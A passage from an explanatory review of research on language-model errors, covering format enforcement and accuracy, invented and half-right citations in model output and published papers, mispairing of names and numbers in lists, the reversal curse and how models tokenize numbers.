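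Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found the opposite in five models of similar size. On 14 tasks, enforcing the format made every output valid and raised content accuracy in all the models that had room to improve. Llama 3.2 1B went from 77% to as much as 99%. Some of these gains came from fixing simple type errors, such as a price written as text where the schema called for a number. The scoring was also lenient in places. For example, an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." got full marks because the field was present.

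Ray found an exception on a set of simpler tasks, where enforcement lowered the accuracy of two Qwen models but raised that of SmolLM2, which often produced invalid JSON without it. Enforcement can help a model that would otherwise give the right answer in the wrong format. It helps less when the model already gets the format right, as Qwen did with the calendar entries.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating the request for a format and the masking as one change. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested them separately on maths, science and logic questions. Across six open-weight models, asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by masking lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Accuracy changed significantly in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the change already appeared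 with the request alone. Formatted answers also tended to be shorter, which may have left the models less room to work through the problem. Letting a model answer freely and format the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

Newer commercial models mostly avoided this loss of accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost none on average, with or without masking. GPT-5.4-nano also lost none when the prompt only requested a format, but when masking enforced XML, its accuracy in maths fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Masking can evidently make a particular model much less accurate in a particular format, even if its average effect is small.

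Nguyen, Silva and colleagues also compared open-weight models with and without masking while keeping the prompt and format the same. Masking generally matched or improved accuracy on maths problems and on a task of joining the last letters of several names. The largest gains came in models that often failed to produce valid JSON without it, such as Gemma 2 9B, which went from 0% to 87% on school maths. In the letter task, also limiting the answer to exactly four letters raised accuracy by as much as 17.4 points. Without that limit, one model worked out the letters o, y, a and a but wrote "oya"; with it, the model had to add the fourth letter. But the researchers counted correct JSON inside a code block as a failure, which favours masking. Every task also had an answer, so the results don't cover cases where the honest response is a blank.

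The name of a field can change the answer, because the model reads it before writing the value. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed a field's enforced name from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step. On a school maths test, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, while Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 61% to 48%. Usman's closed-choice fields offered only one wording of the escape option, "insufficient_evidence", so models that never used it might respond differently to "unknown" or "no replies available".

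## Why are citations invented or half right?

Models usually invent a reference when they haven't learned a paper that fits the request. They get a reference half right when they have learned only some of its fields, or when they mix up similar papers. Web search helps, but three commercial models with search got every field right in only about half of their references.

### Which fields a model remembers

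The invented marketing reference came from a single request. In the main experiment, Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics, without web access, and checked the 100 references by hand against Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were corrupted (they pointed to a real paper but had at least one wrong field), and 17 were fabricated (they matched no known paper).

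For the references to real papers, Niimi scored how closely the model's version resembled the true record, with 1 meaning almost identical wording. The score rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count, which Niimi uses as a stand-in for how often the paper's details appear in the training data:

$$\text{score}\approx 0.129+0.088\,\ln(\text{citations})$$

On this line, a paper with 100 citations scores about 0.53, one with 1,000 about 0.74, and one with 10,000 about 0.94. A reference can score fairly high and still contain serious errors. The half-invented reference to the *Mega* paper scored 0.80.

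Niimi also identifies two thresholds in how often a paper has been cited. GPT-4.1 starts to recall papers, rather than compose references from likely words, at about 90 citations, and starts to reproduce references almost word for word at about 1,200. The upper threshold is just the lowest citation count (1,248) among the near-perfect references, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy above that level. GPT-4.1 got the year, venue, volume, pages and last author wrong for a paper with 12,218 citations. The sample is also small and covers one model and one discipline, so another sample could easily move both thresholds.

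Among the 68 half-right references, titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation counts rose. Co-authors and journals were nearly always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for highly cited papers. Niimi's explanation is that many kinds of text mention a paper's title and first author, while the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

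The accuracy of the year was almost unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year when there was a lot of research on the topic. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, because the model was asked for "recent" papers and the output template used 2023 as the example year. In all four errors that Niimi describes in detail, GPT-4.1 wrote 2023 for papers from 2020 (two of them), 2021 and 2022. The model was also told to leave a field empty if it was unsure, so the lack of an option to leave the year blank can't explain these errors.

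One of the four concerns "Generative adversarial networks", a paper with 19,612 citations that appeared in volume 63 of *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. GPT-4.1 gave the right authors and journal, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" and the volume as 66. "Generative Adversarial Nets" is an earlier paper by the same lead author, and "A Review and New Perspectives" is the subtitle of a well-known survey co-written by Yoshua Bengio, who is also an author of both adversarial-network papers. Volume 66 is correct for 2023, so the wrong year probably led to the wrong volume.

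The paper is too famous for rarity to explain the error. Niimi attributes it to interference between similar records, and compares this to what happens in a Hopfield network, a mathematical model of memory in which similar stored patterns can merge into one that matches none of them. This is only an analogy, since Niimi had no access to GPT-4.1's internal workings.

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, checked about 108,000 references from nine open models. Authors were the least accurate field in every model. When Qwen2.5-32B listed 15 papers at a time, it got about 40% of titles and years right, but only 13% of author fields. Only 8% of its references were correct in every field. This is compatible with Niimi's result for first authors, because one wrong co-author can make the whole author field wrong.

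Longer lists were less accurate. A Mistral model got 53% of titles right when asked for five references and 34% when asked for 15. Across the study, the first two references in a list were the most reliable. Chen and colleagues suggest that models list the papers they know best first. Citation styles such as APA and IEEE made no significant difference to accuracy, but the models had to return every reference in the same JSON fields, so the requested style may have barely affected what they wrote.

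Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect a wrong field from Qwen2.5-32B's internal state as it processed that field. The classifiers worked well within a single field, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92, but one trained on one field did little better than chance on the others. The model may therefore have no general internal sign that a reference is wrong. The classifiers may also have been picking up on the wording of the references rather than the model's stored knowledge. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) distinguished verified from unverified references with an AUROC of 0.88 using only their text, including features such as the number of authors.

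### References from models with web search

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search switched on. They gave the models the title and first author of each of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, and asked for an entry in BibTeX, a format that reference-management software uses. The papers were either highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, little-cited ones from 2015 to 2025, or recent ones from 2025 and 2026.

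The table shows the percentage of fields that were correct. A DOI is a permanent code that identifies a publication.

| Field | All papers | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
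| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| All fields, including type of publication | 83.6 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 65.0 |

The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were correct in every field. They omitted 10.1% of fields and invented 1.8%. Another 3.5% were partly right, and 1.0% came from a different paper.

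The table overstates accuracy on the author field. Rao and Callison-Burch counted the field as correct if the first author's surname matched, and their prompt had already supplied that name. When they required every author's surname to match, accuracy fell from about 91% to 80%. The prompt also supplied the title, and most title errors were small differences in formatting.

Accuracy was much lower for recent papers, even though the models searched the web for more than 97% of them. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on what they learned in training even when they search, often finding the right paper and then reconstructing its details from memory. But the providers don't reveal whether a model copied a field or recalled it, and memory can't explain the result of one of the study's checks. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 60% for those published in 2025 to 35%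 for those published in 2026, and its reported knowledge ends before both years, in October 2024. Search engines had probably indexed the newest papers less thoroughly.

How each company implements search may also matter. Accuracy was lower for recent papers than for popular ones, by 10 percentage points for Gemini, 35 for GPT-5 and 39 for Claude.

### Replaced entries and single wrong fields

Sometimes a model returns the details of a different, real paper. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5 for "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy", from the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*. It returned "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy", from the *International Journal of Urology*. Both papers have the same first author and year and cover the same disease, and the volume and pages that GPT-5 gave match the wrong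 journal.

More often, only one or two fields are wrong. Gemini correctly identified "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks", a 2012 conference paper, but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Both ranges are nine pages long. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the model remembered the paper's length but not its position in the volume. But nine pages was a common length in those proceedings, so the model could have got the length right without remembering it for this paper.

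Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 895 had one or two wrong fields. Only 14 were replaced entries, which Rao and Callison-Burch define as having at least three fields from another paper. The remaining 463 had three or more errors of mixed kinds.

### How field errors add up

Suppose that an entry has $k$ fields, that each is correct with probability $p$, and that errors are independent. The probability that the whole entry is correct is then

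$$P(\text{entry correct})=p^k$$

Even a low error rate per field makes it likely that a long bibliography contains an error. If each entry had eight fields and each field were correct 99% of the time, about 8% of entries would contain an error, and only about 4% of 40-entry bibliographies would be free of errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch checked 23,103 fields in 2,793 entries, or about 8.3 per entry, and 83.6% of the fields were correct. If errors were independent, about 23% of entries ($0.836^{8.3}$) would be fully correct. In fact 50.9% were, so errors must cluster in some entries. This is partly because the average combines easy papers with hard ones, but errors also cluster within each group.

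| Papers | Fields correct | Entries fully correct if errors were independent | Entries actually fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 92.7% | 53% | 64% |
| Little-cited | 82.0% | 19% | 47% |
| Recent | 65.0% | 3% | 30% |
| All | 83.6% | 23% | 51% |

The third column assumes 8.3 fields per entry in every group, and the last column averages the three models.

About 3,800 fields had errors. The 895 entries with one or two errors account for at most 1,790 of them, so more than half must be in the other 477 faulty entries. Those 477 make up only 17% of all entries and average at least four errors each.

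An error in one field often comes with errors in others. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. When the author was wrong, the title was also wrong 71% of the time, but only 33% of wrong titles came with a wrong author, since many title errors were just formatting. Fields omitted together are a more likely cause of the strong links than replaced entries, which is Rao and Callison-Burch's explanation. Omission was the most common error, and in 23 cases a model returned no usable entry, so every field was missing. Only 14 entries were replaced, which is too few to explain the links.

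### Why fabrication rates vary so much

Two large audits in 2026 reported very different ranges of hallucination rates. Naser checked 69,557 references from ten models in four academic fields and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues) checked 331,809 references from 13 models in 40 areas of computer science and found rates from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

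Differences between models explain only part of this, because the same model can have very different rates in the two audits. DeepSeek V3.1's rate was 14% in Xu and colleagues' audit and 29% in Naser's. Llama 4 Maverick's rate was higher in Xu and colleagues' audit, at 46% compared with 34%.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on how closely a reference has to match a database record. Naser scored matches from 0 to 100, mostly on the title but also on authors and year, and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated. Lowering the cutoff to 65 cuts some rates by more than half.

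| Model | Hallucination rate, cutoff 80 | Hallucination rate, cutoff 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

The lower cutoff is probably a better test of whether a work exists. When Naser had another model check samples by web search, it found that 71 of 75 references with scores from 65 to 79 were real. This band makes up 58% of the references that the stricter cutoff counts as hallucinated, so the headline rates mix corrupted citations with fabricated ones. Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so they accept a reference with a real title and an invented journal.

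The rate also varies with the topic and age of the papers. Naser found a rate of 27% for AI and language processing and 50% for structural engineering. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the average ranged from 29% for research on language to 80% for research on digital libraries. It also rose from 28% among references dated 2000 to 99% among those dated 2025. The prompt can have a large effect too. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invented, and most combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt.

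A model can also lower its error rate by citing fewer papers and more famous ones. Given the same prompts, GPT-5-mini listed 3,555 references and Llama 4 Scout listed 8,952. The real papers that GPT-5-mini cited had a median of 1,036 citations, compared with 362 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If models memorize highly cited papers best, as Niimi found, GPT-5-mini's low error rate may partly reflect its choice of papers.

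Newer models are not always more accurate. The rate fell from 45% to 11% between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% to 57% between Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5. Most of the models in these audits date from 2025. Some newer ones do better, such as GPT-5.5 in Mobini and colleagues' test.

### When the request is stricter

In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Those written without such requirements contained unsupported claims more often than fabricated citations. Loosening the requirements may therefore only move the errors into the text, where they are harder to check.

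In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for references on 144 questions under different constraints. When the prompt asked only for five references, 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's matched a database record. When the prompt also required references from a set period, typically about five years ending in 2025, that share fell to 11.9%. GPT-4o's share fell from 23.5% to 1.9%.

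Yet no more than 2.6% of any model's references broke the date rule. A model can easily write a year within the period without knowing a real paper from it. A program that checked only the format and the dates would have accepted nearly all of these references.

A constraint in the prompt seems to do most harm when it steers a model towards papers it hasn't learned. In Naser's audit, all ten models hallucinated more when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones. Naser gives the rates as 74% and 55%, but both are above the audit's overall rate of 42%, so the direction of the difference is more informative than the exact figures. Strictness alone probably isn't the cause, because the same constraint can affect models differently. When the prompt asked for eight references covering several approaches to a topic, Claude's share of verified references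 rose to 47.5%, while Qwen 2.5 14B's fell from 9.0% to 2.0%.

### Invented references in published papers

Invented references in published papers are hard to count because people also make citation errors and software makes mistakes when reading reference lists. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects the same project's earlier estimate that 17.0% of the citations in 50 AI survey papers could not be traced. An automated audit can flag a real identifier as invented if the software loses a space while reading a PDF, and it can count a fragment of a table as a reference.

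Xu and colleagues used software to search 2.2 million citations in papers from AI and security conferences, then checked by hand the 2,530 it flagged. Only 739 were invalid. Some of these can't have come from ChatGPT because they predate its release. For example, a security paper from summer 2022 cites a 2021 conference paper that does not exist. More typical of a language model is a 2025 paper's reference to "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, in the *Journal of Software Engineering*.

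That audit found that the share of papers with at least one invalid citation rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites another count, from three language-processing conferences, in which the share of papers with hallucinated references rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

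The largest audit is by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers that authors share before or without peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published journal articles. The researchers estimated the number of invented references in four steps:

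1. They looked up every title in an index built from two bibliographic databases, which matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used a language model to remove items that weren't academic references and to correct badly extracted titles. This reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%.
3. They searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.
4. They subtracted the unmatched rate from before language models came into wide use, and treated the excess as hallucinated.

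By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and humanities. Assuming the trends continued through the end of the year, the researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

They consider this estimate conservative. The method checks only titles, so it misses real papers cited with the wrong authors or pages and real papers that don't support the claim they accompany. It also accepts a title that several papers cite, even if nobody can find the work. Invented references increasingly appear in Google Scholar this way, so the third step may miss more of them over time. However, the estimate could also be too high, because the subtraction counts the whole increase as due to language models. Papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing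 did have more unmatched references, which supports that assumption but doesn't prove it.

The invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10%) grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. Rates were higher among small teams and less experienced researchers. Compared with last authors on similar papers, those on affected papers had 62% fewer earlier publications on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central.

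Invented references also credit the wrong people. The real researchers they name have, on average, 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. This may be because models put together author lists from names that appear often in their training data.

Screening catches relatively few of these references. Submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected had about 4.5 times the hallucination rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got through. Zhao, Wang and colleagues also checked the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

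### Court filings and business reports

Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York attorney who submitted filings with false AI-generated citations. A federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up each citation, but most of the reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey don't check references thoroughly.

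Business reports often have no opposing side to check them. In one case, covered by Hale (2026) in *A major KPMG report on AI*, the accounting and consulting firm published a report about AI that contained many hallucinations.

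## Why do lists pair names with the wrong numbers?

A language model can attach a number to the wrong name because it finds a list entry partly by its approximate position and partly by the name itself. Position is unreliable in the middle of a long list, and the model can mix up names that resemble each other. If it recalls the list from memory instead of reading it, it can also confuse similar people or fail to retrieve a fact that it learned in the opposite order.

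Suppose a teacher gives a model a roster that reads Rossi 71, Chen 64, Okafor 58, Lind 83. There are 24 ways to pair four names with four scores, and only one is right. With ten names and ten scores, there are more than 3.6 million. Each version of a roster contains the same names and scores, so the only possible error is pairing a name with the wrong score.

### Three ways to find a partner

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how a model that has read such a list finds the right partner for an item. They found three mechanisms that work together. Applied to the question "What did Okafor score?", they are:

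- **Positional:** the model works out that Okafor is in the third entry and retrieves the score from the third entry.
- **Lexical:** the model looks for the entry that contains "Okafor" and retrieves the score from it.
- **Reflexive:** the model picks up a pointer that leads directly to "58".

Models need the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who scored 58?" A transformer passes information only forwards, so in "Okafor 58" the position of "Okafor" can't hold information about the score. The model instead stores a pointer to "Okafor" at the position of "58". When "58" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to the name.

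### Telling the mechanisms apart

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same entry, so you can't tell from a correct answer which one produced it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with interchange interventions, which copy part of a model's internal state from one prompt into its processing of another. Their example uses names and foods.

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
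| Entry 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Entry 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Entry 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Entry 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The intervention has three steps:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and save its internal state at the last token, in the last layer before it retrieves the answer. This state holds whatever the model is about to use to find "pie".
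2. Run the model on the original prompt and overwrite its state at the same place with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read the answer.

If the saved state means "the second entry", the model will answer "jam". If it means "the entry with Ann", the answer will be "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original prompt. If it is a pointer to "pie", the answer will be "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer will still be "tea".

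The model could also have answered "pie" because the saved state already contained the word. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the original prompt. The model didn't answer "cod", so the state must have held a pointer that matched nothing in the original prompt. When they made the swap one layer later, after retrieval, the model did give the answer from the second prompt.

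The researchers tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They ran two tasks on all nine models and the full set of ten tasks on two of the models. In lists of 20 entries, the positional signal determined almost every answer when it pointed to the first or last entry, but only about 20% of answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the other answers there matched none of the three signals exactly but clustered around the entry the positional signal pointed to. The lexical and reflexive signals, by contrast, each favoured a single entry.

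Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives entry $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}[i=i_R]$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and each $w$ is a weight. The first term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ is largest when $i_P$ is in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms adds to the score of only one entry.

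After fitting, the formula's probabilities agreed 95% with those of Gemma 2 2B. This measures how similar the two sets of probabilities are, not how often the formula is right. A formula that used only exact position reached 44%, below the 50% from giving every entry the same probability.

The experiment deliberately makes the mechanisms point to different answers, so the 20% figure isn't an accuracy rate either. In an ordinary prompt they point to the same one. In one of the paper's experiments, the model was 98% accurate before the researchers interfered with it.

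### What to expect in a long roster

These results suggest where row errors should occur, but this is an inference, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked models single questions and didn't have them write out whole lists. Suppose a model copies a roster of 20 students into a table and looks up each score separately. Errors should be rarest in the first and last rows, and a wrong score should usually come from a nearby row. One wrong lookup would repeat a neighbour's score and leave out the correct one, so swapping two students' scores would take two wrong lookups. Similar names, such as J. Martin and J. Martinez, should make errors more likely because the lexical signal can no longer correct a vague position.

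Scores scattered through a long document should be even harder to match to the right names. When the researchers put 10,000 tokens of filler between the entries of a list, Gemma 2 2B's positional signal almost disappeared for every entry in the first half except the first.

Some evidence fits the prediction about neighbours. *TABVERSE* (2026), a test of how models read tables, reports that they often pick a plausible cell from the right column but the wrong row. When asked for a row by its number, they often return the row just above it. But a simpler explanation for many of these errors is that the model counts the header as a row.

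Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, found that similarity mattered more than nearness. They gave models 48 records in random order and asked them to arrange the records in nested JSON, for instance by putting each student under the right class and school. Of the misplaced values the researchers could trace, 98.6% had moved with their whole record, so a typical error put a student in the wrong class with the right grade.

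When another record took the place of a missing one, the two usually differed in only one identifier, such as the class number. This happened in 86% of cases for Qwen3.5 9B and 91% for Gemma 4 12B, compared with about 12% for records picked at random. Whether the two records had been neighbours in the input made little difference. When the researchers made every identifier unique, the number of records that the Qwen model wrote under another valid heading fell from 111 to 8, out of 1,152.

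The disagreement may come partly from the design of the models. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the interchange interventions on 22 models. Each of the nine models in the original study encodes token position the same way in every layer, while newer families such as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 vary the method between layers. The nine of the 22 models that vary the method all relied less on position than any of the other 13. Among answers that one of the three mechanisms could explain, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

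Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that differed only in this part of their design. Each model had to find the value that belonged to one of four keys. Each key was a string of four words, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo".

| Words that the keys share | Same position method in every layer | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 97.0% correct | 88.2% correct |
| 1 of 4 | 90.8% | 73.0% |
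| 2 of 4 | 84.6% | 57.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 70.8% | 52.6% |

Similar keys hurt both designs, but they hurt the hybrid sooner. The hybrid was much better at tasks that called for several values at once, where it didn't have to reject competing keys. An older model might therefore confuse neighbouring rows of a roster, while a newer one might confuse similar names, though nobody has tested both on the same roster.

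Sometimes the right pairing is present in the model but doesn't reach the output. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists of eight pairs, followed by random tokens and a question about one pair. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct partner from the model's internal state. In the 14 models with enough errors to measure, the classifier was right on about 32% of the questions the model got wrong, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from the list. Pushing the internal state towards the classifier's choice raised accuracy in all eight models they tried this on, by 17 percentage points on average, though it also made some correct answers wrong. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was right 98% of the time without this change.

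### Error rates in longer lists

Most tests on long lists count missing or altered values but don't report wrong pairings separately. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to copy lists of long decimal numbers into a program.

| Length of list | Numbers copied, average of all models | Numbers copied, best model (gpt-oss-120b) | Attempts with every number present |
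|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.5% | 100% | 41% |
| 300 | 15.7% | 73.9% | 0% |
| 500 | 7.1% | 35.9% | 0% |

With 500 numbers, more than half of the attempts contained none of them. Some attempts may have hit a limit on output length, and numbers with 20 decimal places are harder to copy than exam scores. The test accepted a number anywhere in the output, so a complete list in the wrong order would have passed.

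Newer commercial models also have trouble copying. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to turn lists of 200 to 500 measurements into Python lists, and accuracy fell as the lists grew. The researchers deliberately used repetitive data, and a separate test showed that more repetition made copying worse. They think models keep their place partly by matching the last few tokens they wrote against the input, so if the same run of numbers occurs twice, a model can continue from the wrong one. The names in a roster should help prevent this, unless they repeat too.

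In *ExtractBench*, by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages to 27.9% on those of more than 50. The researchers say one typical failure on long lists is attaching values to the wrong record, but they attribute the drop mainly to models stopping early. They work for a company whose extraction product came first in the test.

In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted responses that cited a wrong table value or left out a necessary one. On one set of questions about Wikipedia tables, the rate was 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b, 14.0% for Qwen3-8B and 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout. These rates combine errors from mixing up rows or columns with invented and omitted values. After making such an error, a model often repeated it, relying more on its own earlier text than on the table.

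Rosters that change over time also cause confusion, because one name then has several numbers. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that old information interfered with recall of new information more than the reverse in all 39 models it tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), wrong answers came mostly from recent updates when there were few, and from further back as updates accumulated. This resembles the way the positional signal spreads to nearby entries.

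Asking a model to check the pairing may not help. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped two columns and some rows in a table of data from published studies, then had a model check the table. The model missed all 40 cells that the swaps had made wrong, and cited page numbers to support them.

### Lists recalled from memory

When a model recalls a list from memory, it can give one person the number of a much better-known person with a similar name. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes this as a competition between facts that share wording. Suppose the training data often includes the fact that the footballer Maria Silva scored 312 goals, but rarely the fact that Mariana Silva scored 41. A question about Mariana shares most of its words with the common fact, so the model may ignore the part that differs and answer 312.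 As in a row swap, the name and the number are both real, but this error depends on how often each fact appeared in training, not on its position in the list.

A model can also give every pair correctly when asked about each one separately and still get the list wrong. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to sort historical events by date, using only events whose year it had already given correctly. It sorted five events perfectly in 45% of trials, ten events in 10%, and 20 events in none. The order was still roughly right, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for 20 events, and errors were often largest in the middle of the list. GPT-5 made no errors at any length when it reasoned at medium or high effort, so this weakness seems to depend heavily on whether the model works through the list before answering.

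### Facts stored in one direction

A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to name A when asked about B. Researchers call this the reversal curse, after a 2024 paper by Berglund and colleagues.

Training models to predict text from left to right helps explain these mismatches. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the sentence "A is B" trains a model to predict B after A, but doesn't directly train it to predict A after B. Text usually gives a name before a number, so "What did Rossi score?" should be easier for a model to answer from memory than "Who scored 71?"

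The effect is smaller in recent models, but it hasn't disappeared. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the band Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 percentage points to 2.

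In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the link in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But a model could do well on these questions without a link that works both ways. The question supplies the candidates, so the model could test each one in the direction it learned, by checking whether "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" is plausible.

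Experiments on training methods also cast doubt on the idea that a model stores a pair as a single two-way link. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. These methods reduce the reversal curse only if the training makes the model predict the first item as well as the second. Even then, the model appeared to store the two directions separately. *RECALL* (2025) suggests that ordinary training text can sometimes have a similar effect, because when a passage repeats itself, the earlier item appears again after the later one.

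## Why are wrong figures in tables plausible?

A wrong figure in a table usually looks right because the model can infer most of it from the rest of the table. The heading gives the unit, the neighbouring cells show the likely size and number of decimals, and rough arithmetic can supply the leading digits. Often only the last few digits depend on the particular fact, and a reader can't check those without the source.

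### How models read and write numbers

Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split numbers differently. Llama 2's and Gemma's make each digit a separate token, while GPT-4's and Llama 3's group up to three digits into one token. With this grouping, a model writes "$35,820" as four tokens: the dollar sign, 35, the comma and 820. Without the comma, the same digits become 358 and 20, so the first token is no longer the number of thousands.

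The pretraining loss doesn't measure how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the next token is 820, two models that give it the same probability get the same loss, even if one puts 90% on 821 and the other puts 90% on 107. Models still learn which numbers are close to each other, because this helps them predict text.

### Two paths to a sum

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The model doesn't add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. It follows two paths at the same time:

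- **Size:** features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

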